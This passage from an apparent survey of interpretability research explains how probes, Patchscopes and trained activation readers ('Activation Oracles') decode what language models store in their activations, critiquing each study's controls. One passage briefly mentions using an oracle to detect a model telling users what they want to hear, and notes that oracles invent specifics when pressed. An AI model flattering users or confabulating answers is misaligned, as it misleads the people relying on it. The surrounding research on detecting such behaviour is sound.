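$$(2_1 + 1_2 + 7_3) - (3_1 + 1_2 + 0_3) + (3_1 + 5_2 + 0_3) = 2_1 + 5_2 + 7_3$$

so 217 minus 310 plus 350 gives exactly the vector for 257. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tested analogies of this kind on models trained on such sequences, and the nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time. The candidates were only sequences that appeared somewhere in the test, and these were small artificial tasks, not ordinary text.

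### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained networks to translate a language model's activations into a code of this kind. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1, and called the collection a codebook. They then took pairs of related words, many of them from the word2vec analogy questions, and combined them into 114,099 texts such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso". The target for this text was

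$$\text{sign}(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso})$$

where taking the sign turns every entry back into 1 or −1.

Bronzini and colleagues gave the language model the text without its last word. They took the model's activations at the final token from the second half of the layers, grouped them into five clusters, and added up the five cluster averages. They then trained a nonlinear network with tens of millions of parameters to turn this sum into the target. Each of the six language models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters), had its own network.

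On test texts, the networks got about 93% of the entries right, compared with 75% when the researchers scrambled the input activations. A constant guess of −1 would also score 75% if the code turns ties into −1, since the sum of two random entries is positive only a quarter of the time.

To read out the answer, the researchers multiplied the network's output by the vector for Mexico and looked for the closest concept in the codebook. They tested this on the same pairs in a new wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Averaged over the six models, the closest concept was correct 83% of the time, while the models' own next word was correct only 35% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's score fell to 8% with scrambled activations and 10% with unrelated concepts.

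Comparing the probe with the models' answers is misleading in some cases. Llama 4 Scout gave the right next word only 8% of the time, against 87% for its probe. But its most likely next token was a space in 76% of cases, and the right word was among its top five tokens about half the time. The readout may also favour the probe, because the researchers tried several concepts for unbinding and, by their description, chose among the results by similarity to the words in the prompt and to the correct answer.

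A bigger problem is that the network had seen the pair Mexico and peso many times in training. If the activation shows only that the text is about Mexico and currencies, the network can supply "peso" from memory. Scrambling the activation also removes the information about Mexico, so this control can't rule out memorisation. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge the risk and point to the roughly 2% of cases in which the probe returned a word paired with the same key in a different kind of analogy, such as Australia's language instead of its capital. But a memorised pair would usually give the right answer, so counting these errors greatly understates the problem. Leaving whole pairs out of training would be a better test.

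The results also vary by subject. On two of the larger models, the probe found no concept in about 90% of the arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", but in only 1% to 2% of the grammatical ones. Bronzini and colleagues link this to the abstract reasoning that arithmetic requires. It could also mean that the network never learned to recognise the numbers.

The multiplication comes entirely from the training targets. A network that can identify Mexico and peso in an activation could learn to output their product, or any other fixed combination of them, however the language model encodes them. Mexico ⊙ peso also equals peso ⊙ Mexico, so binding Newton directly to Einstein would show that they belong together but not who taught whom.

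For question answering, the researchers trained new networks with plain sums as targets. In one question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the target grew from "name" to "name + ship" to "name + ship + Napoleon" as the question progressed. This task was harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between outputs and targets was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for scrambled activations.

Bronzini and colleagues then applied the probe before and after Llama answered 10,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The extracted concepts' similarity to the question fell by 4.8% overall and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. For example, when asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, Llama answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water", and "hydrogen" disappeared from the extracted concepts. They suggest that Llama's mistakes may come from losing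 focus on the question. But the correlation between the share of question concepts remaining and the quality of the answer was only 0.2, and harder questions could explain it by causing both greater concept loss and worse answers. GPT-2 showed a larger overall fall, 13.7%, but no difference for wrong answers.

The main probe only translates activations into the codebook, so the researchers couldn't use it to edit activations. A preliminary version that also translates from the codebook back into activations let them change the language in which a model continued a text. Success ranged from 20% to 96% across pairs of languages. This shows that such vectors can influence a model, but the experiment doesn't test binding because a language is a single concept.

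### Names and roles in the model's own activations

When the language model itself reads the combined vector, there is no trained decoder that could impose the code. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, used this approach on eleven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. In a typical prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and the question is whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. The researchers changed the activations at particular names in every layer, then had the model answer using the changed activations.

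They first tested whether a name can be separated from its role. They took Eve's activations from a second prompt, about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona, and copied them over the activations at the first mention of Beth. If Eve's activations contained "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it put Eve in Beth's place in the first family, naming Alice as her mother and treating Carol as her daughter.

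Qin and colleagues then proposed that name and role simply add. For a name $n$ in role $s$, the activation would be

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

If this is right, moving someone from the first role to the third adds the same vector whoever they are. To estimate this role-swap vector, the researchers recorded Daisy's activations in two prompts, one with her as the grandmother and one with her as the granddaughter, and subtracted:

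$$\delta = a(\text{Daisy}, \text{third}) - a(\text{Daisy}, \text{first})$$

In a toy version, the first two numbers encode the name and the last encodes the role. If Daisy is (3, 1, 0) as grandmother and (3, 1, 4) as granddaughter, the difference $\delta$ is (0, 0, 4). Adding $\delta$ to Alice at (1, 2, 0) gives (1, 2, 4), and subtracting it from Carol at (2, 5, 4) gives (2, 5, 0). Alice should now be the granddaughter and Carol the grandmother.

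Answers changed as predicted in most models and most of the fourteen kinds of task, which also included company hierarchies and gene networks. The main text plots answer probabilities over 50 trials per condition but gives no overall success rate, so it is hard to say how often the swap worked. The exceptions were all in ordering tasks, such as comparing speeds or positions, apart from cases where the model couldn't do the task even without the swap. Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens in the ordering prompts held copies of the original roles.

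This is good evidence that the models use an additive code, because a vector measured on Daisy changed their answers about Alice and Carol. $\delta$ probably reflects more than where a name appears in the text, since swapping the position information of the first two names barely changed the answers in separate experiments. The experiments used one-token names and relations stated in the prompt, so they don't show that a model stores known facts, such as who taught Newton, in the same way.

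The additive code works only because each person has a separate token. If we added everything into one vector, (Newton + teacher) + (Einstein + student) would equal (Newton + student) + (Einstein + teacher), and we again couldn't tell who had which role. Storing both people in one vector without losing this information requires multiplication, a matrix or something similar. The models can avoid this by leaving each name beside its role and using attention to look up one from the other.

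Qin and colleagues traced this lookup. Attention compares a query with a key computed from each earlier token and retrieves the matching tokens' values. In earlier layers, some keys contain a name and let the model find its role. In later layers, some values supply the name for a role. In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, around 1% of the total, were enough to answer the questions. Changing only values at Alice's token made the model name Daisy as Beth's mother, while it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. The model therefore uses partly separate stored information for the two directions of a relation, even when the prompt states the relation only once.

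### The average of Newton and Einstein

All these methods try to recover the original concepts from a combination. A model might instead treat the average of two entity vectors as a new concept, such as a physicist somewhere between Newton and Einstein. There seems to be no published test of this for named entities.

A linear probe can't settle the question. Because it is linear, the toy probe must give 1837.5 for the average, halfway between its readings for the two men, whether or not that point means anything to the model. It also wouldn't be enough for the model to describe the average as a physicist, since both men were physicists.

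The closest evidence is about common nouns. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) asked models about points on the line between two words' input embeddings. The models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answers about whether it meows depended on its position on the line. When asked to repeat a blend of "apples" and "bananas", a model gave noticeable probability only to tokens related to those two fruits, so the blend hadn't turned into a third existing word. The models may have a concept between the two words, or they may detect both words at once and answer according to the stronger one.

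Vectors for whole sentences can produce more definite combinations. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used SONAR, a system trained to turn sentences into vectors and back. SONAR decoded the midpoint between the vectors for "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" as "I like to walk in the park", which combines the activity from the second sentence with the place from the first. Because SONAR is trained to decode vectors into sentences, this result doesn't show how an ordinary language model would interpret an average of two people.

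A direct test would be to replace a person's activation with the average of the Newton and Einstein vectors, then ask the model questions on which Newton, Einstein and an intermediate physicist would differ. If the model is asked for the year of death, an answer near 1840 would suggest an intermediate person, while probability split between 1727 and 1955 would suggest that the model still detects two people. The test would need many pairs of people and a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a model will usually give some year whatever the vector contains.

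## Asking a language model to describe the vector

A linear probe reads out only one property. If a researcher has a probe for death years and also wants to know Newton's profession, they would need to collect labels for professions and fit a second probe. Alternatively, they can insert Newton's vector into a new prompt, in place of a word, and have a language model complete the prompt. For example, the prompt could be "The year in which x died was", with the vector inserted at "x". The target is the model that computed the vector, and the reader is the model that completes the new prompt. They are often copies of the same model.

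### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a general version of this method that needs no training. The target processes a text containing the name, and the researcher saves the activation at the name's last token. The reader then processes the second prompt up to a chosen layer $l^*$, where the researcher replaces the activation at the placeholder with the saved one:

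$$\bar{h}^{\,l^*}_{x} \leftarrow h^{l}_{\text{Newton}}$$

The reader's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes a continuation. The reader receives nothing else from the first text. But these layers can add information, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the vector held all the information in the answer, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out.

A description in words can show what a fixed list of labels would miss. In one experiment, Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, described its own vectors for "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. The layer 5 vector produced a description of the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the layer 6 vector produced a description of Diana herself. The last token's vector apparently took in more of the name at each step. Descriptions of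 little-known entities matched Wikipedia much less well than those of famous ones.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with linear classifiers on twelve relations in GPT-J. The second prompt stated the relation, as in "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better than the classifiers on six relations and clearly worse on one. The table shows some of the results.

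| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |

The comparison favours Patchscopes in two ways. Half the relations had fewer than 40 examples, and the probe, a classifier, can choose only among answers in its training data. Most companies have different CEOs, for example, so the right name was rarely among those answers. The scoring was also lenient. The researchers inserted each vector into every layer of the reader in turn, and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of any resulting text. GPT-J has 28 layers, so Patchscopes had 28 attempts at each answer and the probe had one.

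*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the choice of layers matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes found an athlete's sport 73% of the time when a correct answer from any layer counted, but 16% of the time with one fixed pair of layers. A better fixed pair might have narrowed the gap.

The method can also chain two relations. To identify the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the end of the company's description and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, the method's accuracy was 50%, compared with 20% for asking the model directly and 36% for asking it to think step by step. The method was counted as correct on a question if any combination of source and target layers gave the right answer,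 and the step-by-step answers had only 20 tokens to reason.

### Readers trained on activations

An untrained reader has to interpret a vector unlike those it normally processes at that point in a prompt. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this mismatch by training the reader, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It uses 16,732 examples. In a typical one, the target receives an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by a conversation. The reader receives the target's activations from one layer, one per token, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The reader is trained to answer correctly. Some examples leave out the activations for the instruction, so the reader can't simply recover the instruction's words.

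*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) expanded the training data to about a million examples. It added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no human labels. The reader gets the activations for up to 20 tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

The prompt for such an oracle contains the layer number, one question mark per activation as a placeholder, and a question. For one vector from layer 18, it could be "Layer 18: ? When did this person die?" After the reader's second layer, the researchers scale the vector $v$ to the length of the activation $h$ already at the placeholder, then add it:

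$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A vector of (0, 20) is rescaled to (0, 5), and adding it to $h$ gives (3, 9). A vector of (0, 2) gives the same sum, so the oracle receives only the direction of each vector. A linear probe also uses the length, so doubling Newton's activation in the toy example would change the probe's prediction from 1730 to 1710 but leave the oracle's input the same.

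### When the reader recovers only the name

Suppose the reader, itself a language model, is given Newton's vector and correctly answers "1727" when asked what year he died. The vector may have contained the year, or it may have contained only enough to identify Newton, with the reader supplying the year from its own knowledge of history.

The result for CEOs has the same two explanations. Linear relational embeddings never exceeded 6% for CEOs in GPT-J, while Patchscopes reached 48%. The vector might contain the CEO's name in a form that a matrix can't extract. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-J could answer from text, so the reader, also GPT-J, could have produced the name from the company's identity alone.

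Li and colleagues tested how much the second explanation accounts for. They first gave the reader the original text instead of the activations. On six relations, including country to currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% from text alone. With activations, the LatentQA reader also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Pan and colleagues had reported that their reader beat Patchscopes-type methods by 38.2 percentage points and linear probes by 32.2 on similar questions. Those gains don't show that the reader found the facts in the activations.

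Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. With every token's activations, this gave the right currency 82% of the time and the right sport 76% of the time, compared with 79% and 84% for the LatentQA reader. With a single activation, the best figures were 44% for currency and 49% for sport. This drop fits Morand and colleagues' finding that the last token's vector often doesn't contain the whole name.

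Researchers can use a fictional person to test whether an answer comes from the vector or from the reader's own knowledge. If they train the target on the statement that one Edmund Harrow died in 1731 and leave the reader unchanged, the reader cannot get the year from the name alone. They can also use false facts about real people. If the target has learned that Newton died in 1750, an answer of 1750 suggests that the year came from the vector, while an answer of 1727 suggests that it came from the reader's own knowledge. Another option is to use a reader that has never encountered the entity, such as an older model asked about someone who became known after its training ended.

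Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people with six attributes, such as country and favourite food. In one version, the attributes suited the names, so a reader could guess them from the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, the attributes were invented too. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

| Target's training data | Name only, no activations | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
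|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reader received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. For example, it might answer 1727 when the target had learned 1750.

The zeros in the last row are less informative, because a reader may be unable to produce an invented country name it has never seen, even if the vector identifies the country. The researchers therefore also trained the reader on invented people with at most ten values per attribute. The LatentQA reader then averaged 24% over the six attributes, compared with 27% when the target had never learned about these people. Since the reader did no better when the target knew about them, its correct answers probably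 came from its own training or from guessing, which would be right at least 10% of the time.

Activation Oracles did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on 500 texts about each of 100 fictional people, with ordinary attributes, such as pizza or mancala, that had been shuffled. They gave the target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. They had trained the oracle on activations from the original model, so its training did not include these facts.

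For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training data. Often only three to five people shared a value, so always guessing the same value would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The 14% accuracy is therefore good evidence that the oracle can extract some facts that exist only in the target. But the targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly themselves, so the oracle failed to extract most of these facts. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the additional training data made no clear difference there.

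Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the targets may not have stored the facts robustly, because the targets did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

### Vague and invented answers

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) summarizes these tests and reports that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

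An oracle can also answer by recovering the surrounding text, since most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens. If Newton's vector came from a sentence about his quarrel with Leibniz, an answer that mentions Leibniz might only repeat the sentence. On three tasks where such text couldn't help, the oracles scored at or near chance. In one, the target model had been given an arithmetic problem but hadn't started its answer. When asked for that answer, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. This makes it less likely that an oracle could give death years, though the target may not have computed the answer by then.

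The choice of score explains some of the poor results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) asked the original oracle yes-or-no questions about whether a target model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The oracle's accuracy was 50%, because Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. But the relative probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" ranked a random true case above a random false one 83% of the time.

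Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle had to answer it from the activations for the first part, so recovering nearby text helped little. They also used more text written by the target, took activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the injected vector. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. A separate score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They still call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles frequently invent things.

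In one remedy that needs no training, the researchers asked for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer. The filter doesn't solve the problem of name recovery, since a reader that recognises Newton could answer 1727, the year he died, all ten times.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, divided the reader into two models. The first reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing the question, and the second answers from the reconstruction alone. They rewarded the first model for preserving the text's general meaning, details, names and numbers. The table shows how well each method answered questions about texts of up to 64 tokens, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

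| Method | General meaning | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Activation Oracle | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| LatentQA | 42.2% | 52.7% |
| Reconstruction, then answer | 59.3% | 62.4% |

The same model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, which may favour the new method. In 28% of the method's reconstructions, at least half of the phrases were repeated.

This approach shows whether the first model recovered the name. If the first model writes "Isaac Newton" and the second gives 1727 as his death year, the year came from the second model. But a method trained to reproduce the source text is a poor way to find out what the target encodes beyond that text. If the prompt was only "Isaac Newton", a perfect reconstruction wouldn't include his death year, even if the vector did.

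### Readers compared with linear probes

A probe needs labels for each property, though sometimes only a few. Buckmann and colleagues' probes for economic statistics were useful with 25 labels. An Activation Oracle needs about a million training examples, but Karvonen and colleagues trained one for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 GPU hours. Once trained, it can take new questions without new labels, which makes it useful for exploring what a vector might contain, as in the case of Diana.

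For a specific question with labelled data, a probe is usually the better choice. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes, even after additional training on narrow tasks. A probe's error can also be measured, for example as the number of years by which it misdates Newton, whereas an oracle's answer may change with the wording of the question.

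Name recovery is less of a problem for a probe. A probe is a weighted sum, so if Newton is not in its training data, it has nowhere to store the year 1727, although it can still estimate his period from words associated with his name. An oracle's failure to mention a fact also doesn't show that the fact is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

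A researcher can use an oracle to find a possible property and then fit a probe to test it. Checking the oracle's accuracy on death years would require the same list needed to fit the probe, a list of people with known death years.
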